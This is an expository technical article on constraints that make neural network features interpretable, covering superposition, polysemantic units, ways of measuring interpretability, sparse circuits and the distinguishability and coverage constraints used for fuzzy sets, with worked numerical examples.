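# Training constraints that keep a neural network's internal features readable to people

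## How learned features become unreadable, and where a constraint can act

Training constraints for readability are restrictions that engineers place on a neural network while it learns, so that people can later say what its internal parts respond to. Ordinary training adjusts the network only to make its outputs accurate, and the inside of a modern image classifier or language model ends up as mostly numbers that nobody can interpret. Readable features could help people oversee these networks, because tests of behaviour cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that someone who could list every feature of a network could also begin to rule things out, such as machinery for deceiving its users.

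### Layers, units and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds an offset to each result, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation vector, and each of its coordinates is a unit, or neuron.

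A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation" or "has a red wing". Researchers have not agreed on a much stricter definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three and tentatively favour defining a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that a feature affect the network's behaviour when someone strengthens or weakens it. A feature or unit is readable, or "interpretable" in the literature, when a person can state what it responds to and predict when it will be active.

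Training starts with random weights, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. Because the loss depends only on the outputs, it does not favor either of two networks that produce the same outputs, however different they are inside. Suppose a layer without a nonlinearity has two units, one active on French text and the other on program code. Rotating the layer's activation vectors by 45 degrees and building the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged, but each unit now responds to both French and code.

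A ReLU removes some of this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the layer changes what it computes. Elhage and colleagues call the coordinates of such a layer a privileged basis. Features are somewhat more likely to line up with units in this basis, but they aren't guaranteed to. Early layers of the vision network InceptionV1 contain units that detect curves, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that clean units seemed rare in large language models. Oskin (2026) writes more generally, in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, that the hidden units of a conventional layer "have no reason to be individually meaningful".

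### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. An observer learns very little from seeing that such a unit is active, and a weight leading out of it is no easier to interpret.

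The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activation vectors. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data whose features they had defined. Each network compressed a list of feature values into a shorter vector, then reconstructed the list through a ReLU. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the number of features stored depended on how often they occurred. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

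*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. The readout for each feature is the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, passed through a ReLU. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5.

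| Features present | Activation vector | Reading of feature 1 | After the ReLU | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When only feature 2 is present, the interference on feature 1 is negative and the ReLU removes it. Errors begin when features occur together. If feature 1 and one other feature are present, feature 1 is read as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the vector is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading it could tell the two inputs apart.

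How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each is present independently with probability *p*. The expected squared error, summed over the three readings, is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. Giving two features a dimension each and always reporting the third as absent produces an expected error of *p*. At *p* = 0.01, sharing the dimensions produces an error of about 0.00015, while dropping the third feature produces 0.01. Sharing has the lower error until each feature is present on nearly half of all inputs. This result requires the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues show that in the corresponding network without one, interference makes it never worthwhile to store more features than there are dimensions.

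Representing more features than there are units makes individual units respond to several features. In the layout above, the second unit reads 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3, and the first responds to all three features. Rotating the layout does not prevent this, because two axes cannot line up with three directions. In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues found that the mixing increased gradually as features became rarer. They trained 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, each unit responded to a single feature. When features were present a tenth of the time, a few units were slightly mixed, and at one time in a thousand every unit was highly polysemantic.

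### What later work has confirmed and revised

Superposition is known to be possible. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats the toy networks as proof that it occurs in at least some situations, and traces the idea to earlier studies of word embeddings. The evidence is less direct for trained language models. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which single neurons responded to a compound word and also to unrelated phrases, while the sum of three such neurons separated the compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. Superposition would produce that pattern, but the researchers did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

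Units can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the rotated French-and-code layer, where no directions overlap. Units can also become polysemantic in networks with at least as many units as features, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues that Shi and colleagues report. Random initial weights can start several features on the same unit, and a penalty that encourages sparsity can then keep them there, so such a penalty may not always separate features. More encouragingly, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that toy networks have both monosemantic solutions (one feature per unit) and polysemantic ones, and that the path of training determines which they reach.

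Some apparent mixing may also come from how researchers count concepts. A neuron active for both "lender" and "riverside" may seem to combine unrelated concepts, though both are senses of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neurons' responses to the same word with different meanings and to different words with the same meaning. The shared word consistently produced more overlap, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Cammarata has proposed that much apparent polysemanticity comes from units that generalise across related patterns, an idea that motivates *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons of an ordinary language model were enough to control its behaviour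 on a test of subject–verb agreement. So the untreated network is probably less opaque than the 2022 picture implied. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause, and a constraint aimed at superposition alone may leave the rest in place.

### What a training constraint is

A constraint can enter training in three ways. Engineers can build it into the architecture, for example by passing each unit through a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. They can let gradient descent take its step and then project the weights back into the permitted set. The weight-sparse language models that Barez and colleagues describe work like this: after every step, training keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the others to zero. Or they can add a penalty to the loss, so that the network minimises

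task loss + λ × violation,

where λ is a weight chosen in advance. Architecture and projection give a hard constraint, one that holds exactly throughout training. A penalty gives a soft constraint, which makes violations costly but possible.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that the penalty weight λ sets how heavily the requirement counts against accuracy, but not what level of the requirement the network will reach. In their example, finding a λ that set half the network's weights to zero took seven complete training runs. They also give a one-variable problem in which no λ works, because the limit has no effect at any value below a threshold, and every value above it pushes the restricted quantity to zero, past the desired solution. One remedy is to specify the level and let the algorithm adjust λ during training. Ramirez and colleagues accept that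 a fixed penalty may be suitable when the requirement is only a preference, and readability is often only a preference. But a reader comparing results should know whether "sparse" describes a guaranteed level or the level a particular λ happened to produce.

A penalty meant to make units readable can also be satisfied by units that carry no information. Oskin found this with a language model whose units take values between 0 and 1. To push each unit towards 0 or 1, training penalised *v*(1 − *v*), where *v* is the unit's value. The penalty is largest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. Its average equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of *v*, where μ is the unit's mean, so it is zero both for a unit that switches cleanly between 0 and 1 and for one stuck at 0 on every input. When the penalty was strong, training produced stuck units. Adding a second penalty on units that vary too little fixed this,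 and Oskin reports language-modelling quality on a par with a conventional network.

The alternative to a training constraint is to train normally and explain the finished network. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activations as combinations of many candidate features. Elhage and colleagues described the trade-off in 2022. Analysis after training cannot harm the network's performance, which is a considerable advantage, but the analyst does not know how many features to look for, and the features found are not parts of the network's own structure. The analyst must also deal with whatever overlap between features remains. During training, interference between features raises the loss and so discourages superposition, but this pressure ends once the weights are fixed. The same paper allows for combining the two approaches, using a constraint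 to reduce the overlap and later analysis to deal with the rest.

### Shape, name and number

Constraints also differ in what they hold fixed. Some fix a feature's shape, meaning how its value may vary with the input. Examples are Oskin's bounded units and the older constraints on fuzzy sets, which keep the curves for words like "low" and "high" distinct enough to deserve separate words. A good shape makes a value easy to read as a degree of presence, but it doesn't show what is present. Although most of the bounded units in the feed-forward layers of Oskin's model were selective detectors, only about half wrote an output that translated into a recognisable category of words.

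Other constraints set each unit's meaning before training. People choose a list of concepts, label the training examples, and train one unit to match each concept. Barez and colleagues call this a semantic constraint and contrast it with structural ones such as sparsity. The units exclude any feature not on the list, so the network is less accurate when the task depends on an omitted feature.

A third group of constraints limits how many units are active at once, or how many connections there are between them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only the most strongly activated units of certain layers stay on. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Under these limits, the network can still form features that nobody specified in advance,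 so people have to work out what those features are.

In the example of the three spokes, if each of the two units must carry a single feature, no unit is left for the third. The network must either drop that feature, which lowers its accuracy somewhat, or add a third unit, which requires more computation. Elhage and colleagues saw the first outcome when they penalised the total activation in their toy networks. Superposition disappeared and the loss rose, in effect because the penalty removed features below a certain importance. They expected the tradeoff to be severe in language models, which store facts about people mentioned less than once in a million words. Researchers still dispute whether a tradeoff that severe is unavoidable, partly because computation need not grow in proportion to the number of units if most of them stay idle.

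A constraint should be judged by how readable it makes the features, how much accuracy it loses and how much computation it adds. Testing a single network isn't enough, because almost any degree of readability is possible if the model is allowed to perform poorly. It is more informative to compare families of models along the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot become more readable without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming less readable. OpenAI plotted its sparse models this way, using the size of the circuit needed for simple tasks as a proxy for readability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the model less capable. Increasing the model size improved the whole front, giving smaller circuits at the same capability.

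## Measuring whether a feature is readable

To plot readability against accuracy, researchers need a number for readability, and the available metrics measure different things: whether a person can name the pattern a unit responds to, whether that name predicts when the unit will be active on new inputs, and whether the network uses the unit as the name suggests. Suppose a unit's twenty strongest activations all fall inside quotations. A person can easily name this pattern "inside a quotation", but if the unit is also weakly active throughout program code, the name predicts its activity poorly. Even if the name predicted well, later layers might ignore the unit rather than use it to close quotations.

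### Naming and prediction tasks for people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people could predict the activity of single units in image classifiers. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. Crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units from nine models, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

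With real photographs as the reference images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time. Units were no easier to predict in larger models (6.8 million to 89 million parameters) or in models trained on more images (1 million to 400 million). They were slightly harder to predict in the newest designs than in GoogLeNet, the oldest. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that engineers who want readable units will have to train for them explicitly.

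The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply. People had recognised what activated a unit most strongly without understanding the rest of its behaviour. Units that were active on fewer images were no easier to predict, which is evidence against the idea that sparsity alone makes a unit readable.

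Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a similar task for text. The rater sees five excerpts, four of which activate a unit, and has to find the odd one out. The researchers did the task themselves on 56 sparse autoencoder units and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They consider it an advantage that the task needs no written description, since a person may grasp a pattern that is hard to put into one sentence. But the task cannot show whether a particular description of a unit is correct.

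In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested names by asking crowd workers to mark the images that a proposed name fitted. They then estimated the correlation between those marks and the unit's activity over all inputs, including weak activations. They tested five automatic naming methods on 100 units in each of two image classifiers. The best method's average correlation was only 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Rater mistakes explain some of the shortfall, since workers were wrong about 13% of the time on images with known labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also suspect that several methods produce names that are too specific because they use only a unit's strongest activations.

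### The automated interpretation score

Human testing is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a procedure in which language models do both the naming and the predicting. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Record the unit's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word) in 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
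2. Show a language model five of the twenty fragments that activate the unit most, and ask it to describe what the unit responds to.
3. Give a language model this description and ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

With *a* for the actual activations, *p* for the predicted ones and bars for averages, the score is

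*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²].

Suppose a unit is active only on numbers inside quotations, and its description is "inside a quotation". In a ten-token text, four tokens are inside the quotation and one of those is a number. The model predicts equal activity on all four, including the three where the unit is inactive, so the description scores only 0.41. The description "a number inside a quotation" would score 1. Few ordinary neurons score nearly that high. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Bills and colleagues scored all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 reached 0.8.

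Predicting a unit's activation on every token takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use simpler variants. In detection, the model predicts whether an excerpt activates the unit at all. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens in an excerpt fit the description.

Language models and people agree fairly well when they do the same task. On the odd-one-out test, Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between their own scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the describe-and-predict procedure on 30 autoencoder units. Their predictions matched the language model's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators who had not seen the automated scores judged whether interpretations of 40 features were plausible, and each agreed with the system's verdict on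 more than 92% of them. There is less evidence for images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a language model's scores and those of 16 people, but they had only 14 usable images and two units, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a less encouraging comparison. A language model and a panel of three psychologists separately judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286, including 103 of the 138 that the psychologists accepted. It therefore found about three quarters of the features they considered valid, but they rejected nearly two thirds of its selections. Such a model can be used to shortlist features, but people still have to check them.

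Test items can also give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. The software had cropped most activating excerpts so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the highlighting from the software, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 under a more cautious assumption about that highlighting.

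Chen found no sign that the language models had used this shortcut, though few test items could have revealed it. When Chen removed the cue by cropping text at random positions, one scorer's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.331 using the real descriptions and at 0.013 using descriptions shuffled between features. The descriptions therefore carry information. Chen recommends publishing each score beside the best score a rule can reach without the description. Such a baseline would also be useful because researchers have obtained good scores even for features of networks with random weights.

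Scores for a single unit are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. For token-by-token prediction on one small language model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring units under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many units were steadier, so comparing two training methods can still be informative if the same researchers score both in the same way, preferably with several draws. Comparing scores from separate papers is much less informative.

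Measuring sparsity instead does not avoid these problems. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. All of them reconstructed the original activations well, but their average automated scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and neither sparsity nor the other standard measures tracked those scores closely. The distinguishability indices used for fuzzy sets call for the same caution, because they measure the overlap between curves without any test on human readers.

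### Changing a feature and checking the effect

All these scores compare a unit's activity with the input, so they cannot show whether the unit affects the output. Researchers test that by intervening on the unit. In mean ablation, they hold its activation at its average over a large dataset, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. In steering, they set the activation to a chosen value and see whether the output changes as the unit's name would suggest.

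Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. Arora and colleagues define its faithfulness as

[*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing)],

where *m* measures performance, "circuit" means that they have ablated everything outside the circuit, and "nothing" means that they have ablated everything. A value of 1 means that the circuit is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour. To measure completeness, they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network running. A perfect circuit then scores 0, because the rest of the network cannot do the task without it.

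A small circuit can be enough to reproduce a network's prediction without being necessary for it. *Sparse Transformer* reports tests of both properties for 16 prompts. Keeping only 20 neurons preserved the probability of the correct next word almost exactly, on average, and ablating those neurons typically cut it to about an eighth of its original value. For some prompts, however, removing a small circuit that reproduced the prediction left much of the probability intact, which indicates that other neurons could do the same job. Someone who read only that circuit would understand just one of the ways the network reaches the answer.

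Ablation can show that a unit matters, but not that its name is correct. A better test of the name is to use it to predict behavior that hasn't yet been observed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the technical paper on OpenAI's sparse models. They traced the circuit that determines whether a small model trained on Python code closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Extra opening brackets in a comment made the model close too many. The long-list failure also appeared in conventional models of similar ability.

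In a steering test on a sparse model, Gao and colleagues changed a unit they had identified as recording the type of quotation mark. They then transferred the change to a conventional model coupled to the sparse one. The conventional model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a unit tracking whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

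### Circuit size at a fixed task loss

If a network keeps its features separate, a simple behaviour should need only a few of its parts. To measure this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and the points where layers read and write information) that keeps the task loss at 0.15 when every other node is fixed at its average value (mean ablation). They then count the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes and average the counts across tasks with the geometric mean, so that one very large count doesn't dominate.

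Circuit sizes have to be compared at a fixed task loss, because any circuit can be made smaller if it is allowed to do the task worse. On this measure, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a conventional model with the same loss on its training text. To check whether circuit size is a good proxy for readability, Gao and colleagues also interpreted three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

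Measuring readability by counting connections favours any network that has few of them. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, examined image classifiers from which pruning had removed 70% or 90% of the weights after training. The circuits for recognising a class had about three times fewer weights than the original network's circuits at 70% pruning and nine times fewer at 90%, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. They had slightly more nodes, which Zhang treats as the things a reader must interpret.

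Zhang's circuits captured something the network relied on. In a separate test, Zhang pruned a network without retraining it and then restored some of the weights. Restoring weights inside a class's circuit reversed most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. Gao and colleagues made their networks sparse during training, when the features were still forming. Zhang's results don't overturn theirs, but they are a good reason to report nodes as well as connections.

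### Whether simpler models help people

Circuit size is a useful measure only if people understand smaller mechanisms better and can act on what they understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of this assumption in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two or eight properties of the apartment. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. Every group received the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed. In the first experiment, each group had about 250 people.

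People who saw the two-property formula with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-property formula, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the formula's price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

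The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute it to information overload. The harm did not appear when participants estimated all the prices before seeing the formula, and it nearly vanished when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) likewise found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people recognised the more accurate model. The apartment experiments used laypeople and a formula with named inputs, so the results may not apply to specialists studying a network's internal units. Still, anyone who wants readable features for oversight should test whether they help people catch more errors, because participants in the apartment experiments succeeded at prediction without catching more errors.

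### Reading a trade-off plot

In a trade-off plot such as OpenAI's, each point is a trained model. If one axis shows loss and the other circuit size, lower is better on both. Suppose four models have losses of 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.5, and circuits of 400, 100, 150 and 40 connections. The third is worse than the second on both, so there is no reason to choose it. The other three form the Pareto front, and choosing among them depends on how much accuracy one will give up for a smaller circuit. A new method that reached a loss of 2.1 with 90 connections would improve the front. One that reached 2.6 with 30 would extend it to a smaller circuit at a higher loss.

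The comparison is fair only if the models had similar data, compute and tuning. Losses on Python code and on English prose are not comparable, and extra training data can lower the loss regardless of the constraint. Accounting for compute can change the conclusion. Gao and colleagues compared models at equal loss, but their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as conventional models of similar ability, and neither axis shows this difference. Tuning matters because researchers who try fifty penalty weights for their own method and one setting for the other give their own method many more chances to reach the front.

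Retraining can mislead in the same way. Engineers usually train a pruned network further to recover its accuracy, so Zhang gave an unpruned network the same extra training. The extra training alone changed the measures of neurons and autoencoder features about as much as pruning did. Without this control, those changes would have seemed to come from pruning.

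## Distinguishability, coverage and other constraints on fuzzy sets

A value can belong partly to a fuzzy set. The set's membership function gives the degree of belonging, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), so a room at 17 °C can be "cold" to degree 0.3 and "mild" to degree 0.7. Engineers first used fuzzy sets to write controllers as rules that people could read. In the 1990s they increasingly tuned the sets on data, partly with methods borrowed from neural networks, and the tuned sets often no longer matched the words used to label them. In response, researchers proposed constraints on the shape of each membership function and the overlap between neighbouring ones.

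### Rules, and what tuning does to them

Take a heater with three fuzzy sets for the temperature of a room. "Cold" has membership 1 up to 10 °C and falls in a straight line to 0 at 20 °C. "Mild" rises from 0 at 10 °C to 1 at 20 °C and returns to 0 at 30 °C. "Hot" rises from 0 at 20 °C to 1 at 30 °C and stays there. Three if-then rules set the power: if the room is cold, run the heater at 100%; if it is mild, at 20%; if it is hot, at 0%. The output is the weighted average

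*ŷ* = Σ *w*θ / Σ *w*,

where θ is a rule's setting and *w* is its firing strength, the degree to which its condition holds. At 17 °C, the output is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 20% = 44%. When a rule has conditions on several inputs, *w* is usually the product of the memberships or the smallest of them.

A neuro-fuzzy network does this calculation in layers, which compute the memberships, then the firing strengths, then the average. Training can therefore tune the position and width of every curve using backpropagation, the usual method for working out how each parameter of a network affects the loss. But the loss depends only on the output, so if training swapped the curves for "cold" and "mild", along with the power settings of their rules, the heater would behave exactly as before, and the rules would describe a room at 10 °C as mild.

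Zhou and Gan (2009), in *Extracting Takagi-Sugeno Fuzzy Rules with Interpretable Submodels via Regularization of Linguistic Modifiers*, observe that accuracy-driven neuro-fuzzy training usually makes fuzzy sets overlap too much for people to give them distinct labels. De Oliveira (1999), in *Towards neuro-linguistic modeling*, had already pointed out that unconstrained backpropagation cannot guarantee sets that match words people use. He proposed that the sets should meet the semantic properties of distinguishability, coverage, normality, a moderate number of sets, and natural zero positioning. His companion paper, *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization* (1999), translates these properties into nonlinear constraints for use during backpropagation, which, if satisfied, would make it clear which word each set stands for.

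### Typical values, landmarks and the number of sets

Normality requires that at least one value belong fully to each set. If no temperature is fully hot, the word "hot" has no clear example. Many networks use Gaussian membership functions, bell curves of the form exp(−(*x* − *c*)²/(2*s*²)) with centre *c* and width *s*. These always peak at 1, but training can push the peak outside the variable's range. If the variable ranges from 0 to 1, no value has a membership above 0.14 in a set with centre 1.2 and width 0.1.

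Later authors commonly also require fuzzy sets to be convex. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, call a set convex if any value between two others belongs to it at least as much as the less typical of the two. If 12 °C and 16 °C are both cold, then 14 °C must be cold. Some ordinary words break this rule, such as "mealtime", which has separate peaks at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Mencar (2009), in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Information Granules*, gives this example but treats the word as a compound of simpler terms.

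The usual limit on the number of sets per variable is seven plus or minus two, a figure from experiments on short-term memory. Mencar notes that more recent experiments found smaller limits and that psychologists have not settled the question. Alonso and colleagues consider three to five sets convenient. Someone with the rules on a page doesn't have to remember them, so the memory experiments apply only loosely, but some limit is clearly necessary. Destercke, Guillaume and Charnomordic (2008), in *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares*, plot the sets that one accuracy-driven algorithm built from a sample of 106 items. The algorithm had created a Gaussian for every distinct value, and many of the curves were too close together to mean different things. Extra sets also increase the number of rules. With one rule for every combination of sets, three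 variables need 27 rules if each has three sets and 343 if each has seven.

Natural zero positioning requires one fuzzy set to peak at exactly zero when zero has a special meaning. Suppose the heater's input is the room's temperature minus the target. If tuning moved the peak of the "on target" set from zero to 1.5 degrees, the rule for "on target" would apply most strongly when the room was too warm. Alonso and colleagues extend the requirement to other landmarks, such as the freezing point of water, normal body temperature or the ends of the variable's range.

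### Formulas for overlap and coverage

Two sets are distinguishable if they overlap little enough to carry different words. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, list three ways to measure this. The Jaccard index divides the area that the two curves share by the total area under either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = ∫ min(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*)) d*x* / ∫ max(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*)) d*x*.

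It is 0 for sets that do not overlap and 1 for identical sets. The possibility measure is the highest degree to which any single value belongs to both sets:

Π(*A*, *B*) = sup over *x* of min(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*)),

where "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. For two bell curves with different centres, it is the height at which they cross between the centres. Mencar, Castellano and Fanelli (2007), in *Distinguishability quantification of fuzzy sets*, recommend it because it is cheap to calculate and because, under mild conditions, procedures that reduce it also reduce similarity.

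The third measure applies to Gaussians and uses only their parameters. It starts from the distance between the sets' centres and widths,

*S* = √[(*c*₁ − *c*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²],

and converts this distance to a similarity score, 1/(1 + *S*). Low scores are meant to indicate distinct sets, and Khaled and colleagues use a recommended upper limit of 0.45.

Coverage requires that every value belong to at least one set to a sufficient degree. Coverage at level ε means that, for every *x* in the variable's range,

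max over *i* of *Aᵢ*(*x*) ≥ ε.

The coverage level has to be well above zero to be useful, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere. In a two-input rule base that Destercke and colleagues give as an example, the rules cover 99% of the data points if any activation counts, but 66% if a rule must fire at more than 0.1.

Mencar argues for a coverage level of 0.5. The membership of "not cold" is 1 minus that of "cold", so when a value's membership in every set is below 0.5, the negative descriptions fit it better than the positive ones. A temperature might then be best described as "not cold and not hot". People normally have a word for such values, here "warm", so the variable probably needs another set.

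Even when the fuzzy sets cover every variable, all the rules may fire weakly. If three inputs each belong to their best-fitting set to degree 0.5, and the network multiplies memberships, the strongest rule fires at only 0.125. Conversely, Alonso Moral, Castiello and colleagues (2021) show in *Interpretability Constraints and Criteria for Fuzzy Systems* that if every possible input fires at least one rule, the sets must cover every variable.

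### The conflict between distinct sets and full coverage

Put the heater's temperatures on a scale where 10 °C is 0 and 30 °C is 1, and replace its three sets with Gaussians of equal width *s*, centred at 0, 0.5 and 1. Two neighbouring curves whose centres are *d* apart cross halfway between them, at a height of

exp(−(*d*/2)²/(2*s*²)) = exp(−*d*²/(8*s*²)).

This height is the possibility measure for the pair. It is also the lowest coverage between the two centres, because at every other point one of the curves is higher. Any change of width that makes the sets more distinct therefore reduces the coverage by the same amount. For *d* = 0.5, the measures take these values (the Jaccard index counts the area along the whole number line):

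| Width *s* | Height of the crossing | Jaccard index | 1/(1 + *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

At a width of 0.10, the sets are almost separate, but a room at 15 °C is neither cold nor mild to any useful degree. At 0.30, the coverage is good, but the same room is both cold and mild to degree 0.71. If the designer wants coverage of at least ε and overlap of at most δ, the width must satisfy

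*d*/√(8 ln(1/ε)) ≤ *s* ≤ *d*/√(8 ln(1/δ)).

With ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.6, widths from about 0.185 to 0.247 work. With both levels at 0.5, only a width of 0.212 works, and if ε is higher than δ, no width does. Alonso and colleagues note that the two requirements conflict and that designers usually balance them by making neighbouring sets cross at 0.5.

In their desalination model, Khaled and colleagues spaced three Gaussians evenly over each input and set the width to a quarter of the spacing, so neighbouring sets cross at a membership of 0.14. The sets are easy to tell apart, but a value halfway between "low" and "medium" hardly belongs to either. The researchers count the even spacing as coverage, though the sets would need to be about 1.7 times as wide to reach Mencar's level of 0.5.

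### Where the overlap measures disagree

The last column of the table is constant because the score, 1/(1 + *S*), does not change when both sets widen equally. The score also depends on the unit of measurement. In degrees, neighbouring centres are 10 apart and the score is 0.09, well under the limit of 0.45. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same curves score 0.67, which is above the limit.

The centre-and-width score can also be low for sets that share a centre. Two sets centred at 20 °C, with widths of 1 and 5 degrees, have *S* = 4 and a score of 0.2, so they count as distinguishable. Yet their possibility measure is 1, because 20 °C belongs fully to both. Their Jaccard index is also 0.2, because the narrow curve fills a fifth of the area under the wide one.

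A published model comes close to this case. Khaled and colleagues had a clustering algorithm choose sets from the data, to compare with their evenly spaced ones. On a standardised scale, two of the algorithm's sets for flow velocity have centres of −1.3 and −0.3 and widths of 2.4 and 0.2. The pair has a centre-and-width score of 0.29 and a Jaccard index of about 0.08, but the two membership curves cross at a height of 0.93. A typical value of the narrow set therefore also belongs strongly to the wide one.

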